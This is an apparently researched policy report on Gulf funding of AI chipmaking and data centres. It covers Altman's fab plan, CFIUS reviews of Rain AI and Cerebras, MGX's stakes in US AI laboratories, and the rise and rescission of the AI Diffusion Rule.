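CFIUS's power to review the plan depended on the plan's legal form. Altman was considering issuing shares in a new company separate from OpenAI. If that company were American and Gulf funds bought into it, CFIUS could have reviewed the deal, and it was already scrutinising the funds' links with China. CFIUS would have had no authority over an Emirati company building a fab in Abu Dhabi. But such a company would have needed American machines, and some chipmaking equipment needed an export licence for the Gulf.

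G42 made approval harder to get. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, urged Raimondo to consider sanctions on the company and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates. Ludlow and colleagues reported that he cited the company's relationships with Huawei and other blacklisted Chinese firms.

The antitrust concern was about Altman's own position, because US law bars anyone from being a director or officer of two companies that compete directly. It isn't obvious that OpenAI and the new company would have competed, since OpenAI sold AI services and the new company would have made chips. Regulators might also have objected if the new company made chips only for OpenAI. The Commerce Department had another reason to be cautious, because it was about to subsidize fabs in the United States and did not know whether Altman's would complement them or compete with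 them.

### The talks about TSMC and Samsung plants in the UAE

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had each discussed building fabs in the UAE. TrendForce's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly in Talks to Build UAE Plants* (2024) reported that the projects could be worth more than $100 billion and that TSMC executives had visited to discuss a complex comparable to the company's most advanced ones in Taiwan. The UAE would pay for most of it, and Mubadala would play a central role. TSMC said it had no specific plans for new investments abroad, and Mubadala said it had nothing concrete to announce. These talks overlapped with Altman's, but it is unclear whether his pitch prompted them.

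The Decoder's *TSMC and Samsung consider building $100B chip factories in UAE* reports that the companies had discussed letting the US oversee production and shipments. Biden's officials wanted more, asking for control of part of the output in an emergency and for de facto sovereignty over the site, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC eyes UAE for multibillion-dollar chip gigafab*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Abu Dhabi refused, and the talks had died down by the time Biden left office.

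Talks resumed under President Trump. Taipei Times' *TSMC evaluates advanced fab in UAE* (2025) reported several meetings between TSMC, MGX and Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East. They discussed a complex of six fabs like the one TSMC is building in Arizona, where it plans to spend $165 billion. Construction was probably several years away at best, and some senior officials opposed the idea.

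On 3 June 2025, a day after that article appeared, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company had no plan for a fab in the region because it had no customer there (Wu, 2025, *TSMC flags delays in Japan after 'warm' talks with Trump*). His statement doesn't rule out earlier talks. TSMC's customers are chip designers, and none of the large ones is in the Gulf, even though G42 wanted hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Finished processors are also light and valuable enough to send by air, so making them near a data centre saves little.

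### Why a fab worried officials more than a data centre

The Trump officials who opposed the fab thought it much riskier than a data centre run largely by American companies. They and their predecessors objected partly because of who would own the plant. The Decoder reported in February 2024 that the US government didn't want foreign control of the chip supply or too much power for Abu Dhabi in the AI market. An owner can do damage without stealing anything, for example by declining to pay for the next generation of chips, as happened at GlobalFoundries.

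The plant's location would matter even if TSMC owned every share, because the plant would be subject to Emirati law and close to Iran, which has since attacked data centres in the Gulf. Biden's officials proposed American sovereignty over the site, which would have dealt with the legal problem but left the plant exposed to Iranian missiles.

People who work in a fab also learn how to make chips. An advanced process has more than a thousand steps and depends heavily on the experience of the engineers who run it. Trump's officials feared that the UAE would acquire this experience and that China would benefit if the UAE's loyalties changed. Sihao Huang of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told the New York Times that researchers had found Emirati universities working with Chinese universities linked to the Chinese military. Chipmaking secrets could leak through these partnerships,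 though the finding doesn't show that any have. The risk would grow over time, because the first engineers would come from abroad and the UAE would want to replace them with its own people.

If chips ran short, the US government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first at American plants, but it could not enforce such an order on a plant in Abu Dhabi. The demand for a share of output in an emergency was meant to fill this gap.

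It is harder to say whether new capacity abroad would weaken US leverage. A country with its own fab would have another source of chips if the US refused it a licence. But Xataka On's *TSMC Wants to Build a Chip Factory in the UAE* points out that the US could use TSMC's reliance on American technology to block the plant. Even after the plant was built, the US would keep some power over it, because the foreign direct product rule would still cover the chips and a fab soon runs into trouble without spare parts and servicing from American and Dutch suppliers. The US could therefore cripple a fab whose owners turned hostile, but it couldn't take back what the engineers had learned. If American companies had come to depend on the plant, they would lose its chips too.

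### The case for accepting the money

Altman argued to the White House in September 2024 that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would. The plan would also have reduced TSMC's manufacturing costs through Emirati funding and given Nvidia more chips to sell. It would have made the industry less dependent on Taiwan, since a Chinese blockade of the island would not stop a plant in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi had already shown at GlobalFoundries that it would keep funding a chipmaker through years of losses.

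This argument works only if the new fabs add to the world's supply. Trump's officials worried that a UAE project would take money and managers from Arizona, which would mean swapping US capacity for capacity abroad. Jimmy Goodrich made a similar point about Altman's plan in CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*. He wrote that chipmakers were already short of skilled people and that new fabs would draw workers away from existing ones. If the plan did succeed, he argued, it would cause a glut. No glut had appeared by late 2026, but fabs begun in 2024 would barely have opened by then.

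Goodrich instead proposed a joint venture in the United States that would make only the most advanced AI chips. AI companies would invest in it alongside chip designers, a foundry, private investors and the government, so the plant would have buyers before it opened. TSMC already uses this model in Germany and Japan. The plant would be in the United States whoever paid for it, so a Gulf fund could in principle join as a passive investor. The two New York State fabs that GlobalFoundries will run under the US-Japan deal, which Fitzgerald reported in October 2026, also combine foreign money with an American site.

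### What a leading-edge fab needs

However much money Altman raised, he could not have bought extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines faster than ASML builds them. ASML sold 44 in 2024. If each of his 36 fabs had needed only ten, they would have taken the company's entire output for about eight years at that rate, leaving none for TSMC's other plants, Samsung or Intel. Production of lenses, specialised chemicals, memory and packaging would have had to expand at the same pace.

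Finding engineers is probably the bigger obstacle for the Gulf. The UAE has no workforce that could run an advanced fab, so specialists would have to move there from Taiwan, Japan or the United States. Wei told Trump that even in Arizona, a shortage of skilled labour would make it "very, very difficult" to finish TSMC's latest $100 billion expansion within five years.

A fab also depends on local suppliers and roads. Hundreds of firms supply its gases, chemicals and replacement parts, and many keep staff nearby. In southwestern Japan, TSMC delayed its second factory because traffic from workers at the first had turned a drive of 10 to 15 minutes into almost an hour. Japan already has a large chip industry, while Abu Dhabi would have to attract most suppliers from abroad.

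TrendForce named water as a key challenge in its headline. Fabs rinse wafers with extremely pure water between steps, and a large one uses tens of millions of litres a day. The UAE gets most of its drinking water by desalinating seawater, which takes a lot of energy. But TSMC's Arizona site is in a desert too, and fabs can recycle much of their water. Water would add to the project's cost but not rule it out for a country with money and power to spare.

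### From fabs to data centres

By September 2024 Altman had cut his ambition to hundreds of billions of dollars and was trying to win over US officials by offering to build data centres in the United States first. At the White House he presented an OpenAI study that proposed 5-gigawatt sites, each with two million AI chips and costing $100 billion. That is $20 billion per gigawatt, a little over half the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI now projects for OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi. Many people still found the scale unrealistic, and one Japanese official laughed when OpenAI said it was looking for 5 gigawatts.

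Data centres suited the Gulf better than fabs because they need far fewer specialists. They also suited the US government, which could license the chips in batches and leave American companies in charge of much of the operation. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase of the UAE's campus should be running before the end of the year.

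In August 2025 Altman again spoke of trillions of dollars, saying publicly that OpenAI would spend that much on data centres, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. OpenAI also now has its own chip, the original aim of Tigris. In December 2026 it was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of these Jalapeno chips in a leased data centre, according to Emirates 24|7's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026).

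Altman still seeks money from the Gulf, but for OpenAI itself rather than for chip factories. In November 2026 he signed agreements on energy and government services in Abu Dhabi (Al-Monitor, *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*, 2026). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

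The Gulf states' own chip projects are small and mostly avoid fabrication. Saudi Arabia set up a National Semiconductor Hub in 2024 to attract companies that design chips. MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026) found in October that Gulf governments were putting design and assembly ahead of manufacturing. It valued the region's semiconductor projects at $833 million, against $1.68 trillion worldwide. A single leading-edge fab can cost $43 billion, more than 50 times the regional total.

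## Rain AI, Cerebras and MGX: Gulf stakes in US chip designers, laboratories and data centres

While Sam Altman was asking Gulf investors to fund a chip company, the US government was making a Saudi fund give up its shares in Rain AI, a smaller chip company he had backed. CFIUS later cleared the Emirati company G42 to invest in the chip designer Cerebras after a long review. Abu Dhabi's MGX has since bought stakes in three leading American AI laboratories, and no US agency has publicly objected.

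### The Saudi fund that had to sell

Rain AI, a San Francisco start-up, was designing chips loosely modelled on the brain. An ordinary processor uses much of its power moving data to and from memory, and Rain wanted to save that power by doing the calculations in the memory itself. Altman had put his own money into the company. In 2019, before the chips existed, OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of them.

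Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund controlled by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor when Rain raised $25 million in 2022. CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the deal, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

No president has published an order to sell the Rain shares, so Prosperity7 probably complied because it expected a presidential order if it refused. The instruction to sell came after the investment, so the fund probably had not obtained clearance beforehand.

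CFIUS never explained its reasons. Bloomberg pointed out that Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, as US officials were growing wary of Gulf funds with Chinese ties. The small size of the round may also have counted against Prosperity7. A lead investor in a young start-up often gets a board seat and studies the technology closely before investing, and either can bring a minority stake under review. It isn't public whether Prosperity7 had such access, but Rain's value lay mostly in its designs, which an investor with that access could have seen.

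### G42 as Cerebras's shareholder and main customer

Cerebras, in Sunnyvale, California, makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, which other companies would cut into dozens of processors. The chip is the size of a dinner plate and, according to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), 58 times larger than its leading rival. Signals travel much faster within a chip than between chips, so running an AI model on one huge chip reduces delays in moving data. Cerebras claims that its systems run many workloads up to 15 times faster than the leading alternatives.

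Cerebras had little revenue before 2023. G42 had bought roughly 1 per cent of the company for $40 million in 2021, according to the blog TrendFlows, and in 2023 it ordered a series of supercomputers. The first was in California, and G42 could use it from Abu Dhabi over the internet, so Cerebras did not have to export anything. In 2024 G42 accounted for 85 per cent of Cerebras's $290 million revenue. That was about $247 million, six times what G42 had paid for its original shares.

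Also in 2024, G42 agreed to buy another $335 million of shares, and the two companies notified CFIUS. According to TensorFeed, another blog, they then changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, argued that the deal no longer needed a review, and asked to withdraw their notice. CFIUS was still considering the request when Cerebras filed to list its shares in September 2024. The review delayed the listing, and Cerebras announced clearance only on 31 March 2025.

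The companies' argument had some basis in law, because a small stake without voting rights or special access is usually outside CFIUS's authority. But a customer can learn a lot about a chip without owning any shares. G42's engineers, for example, had already worked with Cerebras engineers to train Jais, an Arabic language model.

G42's influence over Cerebras always came mainly from its purchases rather than its votes. A customer that provides 85 per cent of revenue can press for lower prices, earlier deliveries or design changes, and Cerebras could not have afforded to lose that revenue. CFIUS has no general power over sales contracts, so the government would have to use export law to limit what G42 got as a customer.

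Cerebras withdrew its IPO filing in October 2025, citing market conditions. TrendFlows attributes the withdrawal to scrutiny of G42, but CFIUS had cleared G42's investment six months earlier. Cerebras had just raised $1.1 billion from private investors, so it could afford to wait. It filed again in April 2026, and by 11 May it was planning to sell 30 million shares at $150 to $160 each to raise up to $4.8 billion.

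Cerebras depended on Abu Dhabi as much in 2025 as it had the year before. G42's share of revenue fell to 24 per cent, but Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, provided another 62 per cent. Cerebras treats the university and G42 as related parties, and together they paid about $439 million of its $510 million revenue. Cerebras reported a profit of $238 million for 2025, but without a $363 million accounting gain it would have lost about $126 million.

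OpenAI should soon replace Abu Dhabi as Cerebras's main customer. In December 2025 it signed a contract to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computers. The contract is worth more than $20 billion over several years, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, and it can demand immediate repayment if the contract ends for almost any reason except a breach by OpenAI. Cerebras is not allowed to sell certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors, and the two companies will design future models and hardware to fit each other. None of these powers depends on owning shares. A foreign customer could ask for similar ones, and CFIUS would usually have no authority to review the deal if the customer bought no stake.

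### What MGX has bought

MGX owns small stakes in very large AI companies and larger stakes in data centre businesses. It has shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, but has not published what it paid for them. TechBriefly (2026) reported that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

Abu Dhabi already had a stake in Anthropic through Mubadala. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in March 2024, a Mubadala company called ATIC Third International Investment bought about $500 million worth. ATIC stands for Advanced Technology Investment Company, the firm that set up GlobalFoundries with AMD.

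Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, more than four times its February valuation. MGX's gain per share is smaller because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime, but Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, still counted the fund among the main beneficiaries.

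MGX began investing in data centres in September 2024, when it started a fund with Microsoft and the American investment firms BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners. The partners aim to raise $30 billion from investors and, with borrowing, to spend up to $100 billion. In January 2025 MGX became one of the first four shareholders in Stargate, an OpenAI venture that plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

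In October 2025 MGX and its partners agreed to buy all of Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion from funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian firm. Aligned had about 50 sites in the United States and Latin America, with more than 5 gigawatts of capacity running or planned. In January 2026 MGX also took 15 per cent of TikTok's US business and one of its seven board seats.

At first MGX invested Abu Dhabi's own money. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported in June 2026 that MGX had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from other sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and large institutions. These investors do not make MGX less of a state investor under US law. CFIUS rules use ownership of the fund's manager, not the source of the fund's money, to determine whether a foreign government's interest in the fund is large enough to make a filing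 mandatory.

Other Gulf states have made similar investments. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the same Anthropic round as MGX, and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund joined MGX's infrastructure partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft in 2025. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. The Qatari fund said in May 2025 that it planned to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, and the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion over the same period. Both figures cover all industries, and neither government has published a list of investments that outsiders could use to check its progress.

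### The talks with OpenAI in late 2026

In October 2026 MGX was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI by a group of UAE funds, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investment would have been part of a $30 billion funding round. A lead investor usually negotiates the price in such a round, but OpenAI had none and presented a valuation of about $1.4 trillion as fixed. At that valuation, $10 billion would buy about 0.7 per cent of the company.

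Investors paid $11 billion into OpenAI on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Bloomberg's sources (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The sources did not name the investors, so it is unclear whether MGX was among them. The $1.25 trillion valuation is about a tenth below what OpenAI had asked for, so the price was probably less fixed than the company had claimed.

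### When a stake brings influence

A board seat is the clearest form of influence, because directors vote on strategy, help to choose the chief executive and see confidential papers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a seat for MGX, and Anthropic's voting structure leaves outside investors little power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through a special share. At Cerebras, G42 can convert its non-voting shares into ordinary ones, but this would give it little influence, because another class with 20 votes a share has 99.2 per cent of the votes.

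Access to technical information is harder to police than voting rights. CFIUS rules let a passive investor see financial results but not, for example, unpublished chip designs. But an investor deciding whether to put in more money will ask how the next product works, and a start-up that needs the money may answer. This is less of a problem in a company as large as OpenAI, where hundreds of investors cannot all question the engineers.

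Investors can also have influence over a company that expects to need their money again. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a message that Wired obtained that the company would seek Gulf investment. He thought a purely financial stake was much less dangerous than large data centres in the region, but conceded that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give investors "soft power".

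This influence depends on how easily a company could raise money elsewhere. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before it went public. Anthropic could probably do without any one investor for some time, although it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on compute. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and Deutscher reports that it had more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments by July 2026. It will have to keep raising money, so Gulf funds matter more to it than to Anthropic.

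Even so, OpenAI depends far more on other investors. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The UAE funds are discussing $10 billion.

### Faster reviews for trusted investors

In February 2025 President Trump set out an America First Investment Policy, which distinguishes passive investment from influence in roughly the same way as the 2018 law. It is open to passive investors from every country, as long as they get no votes, board seats, managerial influence or access to non-public technology. It also provides for faster reviews when investors from allied countries take stakes in advanced technology companies, and the restrictions on these investors should ease as they verifiably distance themselves from China.

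Trump also wanted CFIUS to stop imposing open-ended conditions on the deals it clears and instead ask companies for specific steps they can complete within a set time. This would make clearance less burdensome for the investor, but a time-limited condition would offer little protection if the investor's loyalties changed after it expired.

The Treasury announced the fast track, called the Known Investor pilot, on 8 May 2025. Frequent investors can give CFIUS details of their owners and foreign ties before they propose a deal, so officials already have some of the information they need when a filing arrives. The legal test for a deal stays the same, and the committee can still oppose an investment by a fund it already knows.

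The UAE had long lobbied for faster reviews, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, and Emirati officials welcomed the pilot. An Abu Dhabi fund's distance from China is difficult to verify. CSIS cites a report that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees Lunate, G42 and MGX. Officials who checked only G42's accounts would see that it had given up its Chinese investments, but not that they had moved to another company he oversees.

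### Whether the money buys policy

The Senate Banking Democrats list ten Trump administration decisions that helped the UAE after a company linked to Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The list includes the clearance of G42's investment in Cerebras, the Known Investor pilot and MGX's stake in TikTok. In July 2026 BIS also promised to favour export applications involving MGX.

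The order of events proves little by itself. CFIUS had begun to review the Cerebras deal under President Biden, and G42 had given up its votes in the new shares before Trump took office, so the committee might have cleared the deal under any president. The Democrats' staff relied mostly on press reports and allege only "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The conflict of interest is much easier to establish, because Tahnoon is a business partner of the president's family and also heads companies that need the approval of the president's government. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the conflict affected any of its decisions.

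Gulf money can also influence policy without going to officials or their families. Cerebras warns investors that changes in the laws applying to G42 or the UAE could harm its business, so it has a reason to oppose new restrictions. OpenAI has a reason to support Emirati projects while it seeks Emirati money. Members of Congress will probably listen more readily to an American chip company than to a foreign government making the same request.

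Defenders of the investments reply that the money pays for computing capacity in the United States. When the US and UAE governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts. Matching that capacity in the United States would cost about $190 billion, at the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI projects for OpenAI's 1-gigawatt site on the campus.

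Gulf investment in American data centres does not necessarily add capacity. The purchase of Aligned could count as such an investment, but the company already existed and had its own expansion plans, so the deal adds capacity only if the new owners build more than Macquarie would have. Money for Stargate is more likely to pay for something new. But American technology companies can raise very large sums without the Gulf, and shortages of chips and electricity probably hold up their data centres more than a lack of money does. Gulf money does not relieve the chip shortage, and a campus in Abu Dhabi draws on the same limited supply.

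The defenders also argue that the investments tie the UAE to American technology. Abu Dhabi now loses money if Chinese companies overtake OpenAI or Anthropic. A G42 representative told the CSIS scholars that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though another admitted that much of it had already lost value.

The UAE's ties to China remain strong outside AI. China is its largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023. In February 2024 the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei covering networks and data centres. As of 2021, e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

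## The AI Diffusion Rule: an attempt to ration chips by country

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually shortened to the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of countries under the limit at about 120, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia were among them.

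Before the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS judged Gulf orders one at a time, and no regulation capped a country's total compute. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it and negotiated with Gulf governments instead. Within months it had approved more compute for one Gulf company than the rule's basic allowance for a whole country.

### Three tiers of countries

BIS (2025) required a licence to send a top-tier AI chip to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some buyers. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy any number of chips for use in those countries or the US. They only had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to outsiders. By default, BIS would refuse licences for China, Russia and all other countries under a US arms embargo. The remaining countries formed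 a middle tier that included Poland, Israel and the Gulf states.

Each middle-tier buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted subsidiaries together with their ultimate parent, so a group could not avoid the limit by splitting a large order among its subsidiaries.

For anything bigger, the seller had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. This allocation had to last until the end of 2027. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards it. Small orders apparently didn't either, because BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States formal assurances.

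Large data centre operators could apply to become "validated end users", which did not need a licence for each shipment. A company from the US or one of the 18 allies could get this status for most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in the US and the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. An American company also had to keep at least half of it in the US. If Microsoft had owned a million H100s, for example, it could have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE.

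A company from the middle tier, such as G42, could apply for the same status in one country at a time. The limit was the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027, and BIS could ask the host government for assurances first.

### What the cap meant in chips

The cap of 790 million TPP per country over three years equals about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, which many summaries rounded to 50,000. But buyers in 2025 wanted newer processors, and only about 13,200 GB300s, at around 60,000 TPP each, would have fitted under the cap. At roughly 35,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts, that is enough for a 38-megawatt data centre.

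In November 2025 the Trump administration let G42 and Humain buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.

| Limit or approval | TPP | In H100s | In GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation, doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| Validated middle-tier company, per country, by end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 |
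| Approval for one Gulf company, November 2025 | 2.1 billion | 133,000 | 35,000 |

One company's approval was therefore for 2.7 times its country's basic allocation, and a third more than the doubled allocation. TPP exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the GB300's high score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. On the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that developers mostly use for training, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. By that measure, 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100s, which is above the basic allocation but below the doubled one.

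The rule would not necessarily have stopped the sale either. If G42 had qualified as a validated end user, it could eventually have bought more than 35,000 GB300s. The difference is that the rule would have required G42 to meet published security standards first, and might have required promises from its government.

The exemption for small orders was the weakest part of the design. Thirty unrelated companies in one country, each buying the maximum, could have imported as much in a year as the country's three-year allocation. In April 2025 Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked BIS to lower the exemption's limit because smugglers could use it.

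### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted exports of AI models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. BIS created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the usual estimate for GPT-4's training.

A developer needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and by default BIS would refuse one for buyers from outside the allied countries. Companies from the allied countries did not need a licence to store weights in a secure facility elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, could have run its best model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi that met BIS's standards, but would have needed a licence to give G42 a copy.

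Two exclusions kept the control on model weights narrow. It did not apply to weights that a developer had already published, since BIS could hardly restrict access to them. It also excluded any model trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best published model, so fewer closed models would have needed a licence as published models improved.

BIS extended its controls to weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips. It also warned cloud companies that if they helped an outsider train a model of this size, the weights would probably end up abroad illegally. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this effectively restricted the computing power that cloud companies could rent to Chinese AI developers, which the chip rules alone had not done.

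### Why the Biden administration wanted limits

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule by what future models might do. It repeated the concerns about weapons and surveillance behind BIS's 2023 rule and cited US intelligence assessments that AI could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. BIS also expected large benefits in areas such as health care and education if "validated entities operating under secure conditions" ran the models, and the rule was meant to let computing power spread under those conditions.

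Officials also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the US and allied countries. The limits on where a cloud company could build served this aim directly, but the country cap would still have let a Gulf state train a model large enough to fall under the new control if it devoted its whole allocation to one project. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a realistic rate for training, its 49,900 H100s would perform the necessary 10²⁶ operations in about 59 days. The state could not have kept up with American companies for long, since xAI already had 100,000 H100s at one site in 2024.

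The cap also limited diversion to China. BIS often cannot tell whether a buyer will pass chips on, but if a country can import only 50,000, no more than that can be diverted through it. The cap restricted honest buyers too, because they shared the allocation with smugglers.

Finally, the rule gave the US bargaining power, because a government could double its chip allocation, or a company could avoid that limit, only by accepting American conditions. The Biden administration had already bargained this way with G42, and the rule would have offered similar bargains to everyone on published terms.

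### Objections from companies and governments

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called the rule misguided on the day it came out and complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. Oracle, which rents out AI chips, had objected a week earlier. Its executive vice-president Ken Glueck predicted that the rule would shrink the market open to American firms and hand much of it to Chinese competitors.

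Microsoft accepted the security standards but objected to the caps. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in countries such as Switzerland, Poland and the UAE would doubt whether they could continue to get enough American computing power, and might turn to China. Microsoft had less to lose than smaller cloud companies because it was well placed to become a validated end user, but it would still have had to plan its data centres around the 7 per cent limit.

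Governments in the middle tier resented being placed there. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, although goods move freely among all 27. Poland, a NATO member that hosts thousands of American troops, got the same allocation as countries with no US alliance. The European Commission told Washington that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The Gulf states had less reason to feel singled out, as they had needed licences since 2023, but a fixed ceiling on chips threatened their plans for data centres of a gigawatt or more.

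Nvidia's immediate losses would probably have been small. Demand for its chips exceeded supply, so it could have sold most of what Abu Dhabi could not buy to buyers in Virginia or Japan. The companies had a better argument about the longer term. A government that expected to hit a cap in 2027 would have a reason to look for another supplier in 2025, and the obvious one was Huawei.

### Whether refused buyers could have turned to Huawei

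Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year, and that most or all would stay in China. The leading version at the time, the 910C, performs about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 12,800, so 200,000 of them would total about 2.6 billion TPP.

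Huawei's whole output would have filled a little over three of the rule's basic country allocations, and the middle tier had about 120 countries. It was also only a fifth more than the Trump administration approved for a single Gulf company that November. Even if Huawei had exported everything it made, it could have replaced American chips for very few buyers.

Kessler's figure may be too low. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chip production, estimated about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, many of them using processors that TSMC made before discovering they were for Huawei. That would be four times as much computing power as Kessler's figure, or 13 basic allocations. But Chinese companies were themselves short of AI chips, and the Chinese government was pressing them to buy Huawei's.

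There is little evidence that Huawei exported AI chips in 2025. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of its Ascend chips, but her ministry withdrew the statement within about a day. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older model to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any deals. Huawei would presumably have offered wealthy Gulf buyers more than a few thousand chips if it could have supplied whole national programmes.

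US law also discouraged potential customers. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS guidance issued in May 2025 prohibited anyone, American or not, from using or selling three Ascend models. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made them in breach of US export controls. BIS initially said in a press release that using the chips anywhere in the world broke US law, but soon replaced it with one that warned of the risks. Even the milder version would worry a company like G42, which needs American licences for its other chips.

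The Huawei argument was therefore weak for 2025 to 2027, the years for which BIS had set allocations. It becomes stronger as Huawei makes more chips, because data centres last for decades and engineers tend to stay with the software they know. Buyers can also adopt Chinese AI without Chinese chips by running free Chinese models on Nvidia hardware. A cap on American chips does little to prevent this and might encourage it, if countries short of computing power prefer smaller models that cost less to run.

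### A rescission that left the rule in place

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare for the rule. On 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia to start a tour of the Gulf, the Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Crowell & Moring told clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) said only that the department had "initiated a rescission".

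The Commerce Department caused the confusion by issuing two versions of its press release. One said it had announced a rescission, and the other said it had initiated one. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the department had followed the law. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued almost exactly a year after the press release, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it.

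The department argued that the press release only began a longer process. GAO accepted this for the planned repeal but not for the order to stop enforcement, which was final and applied to everyone. That order was itself a rule, so the department should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The decision changed little in practice, because GAO cannot make a department enforce its regulations.

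Because the US did not enforce the rule, the Gulf went back to the 2023 licensing system, which had no cap. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that it was unclear when a replacement would come or whether it would be stricter.

### The gap for Chinese subsidiaries

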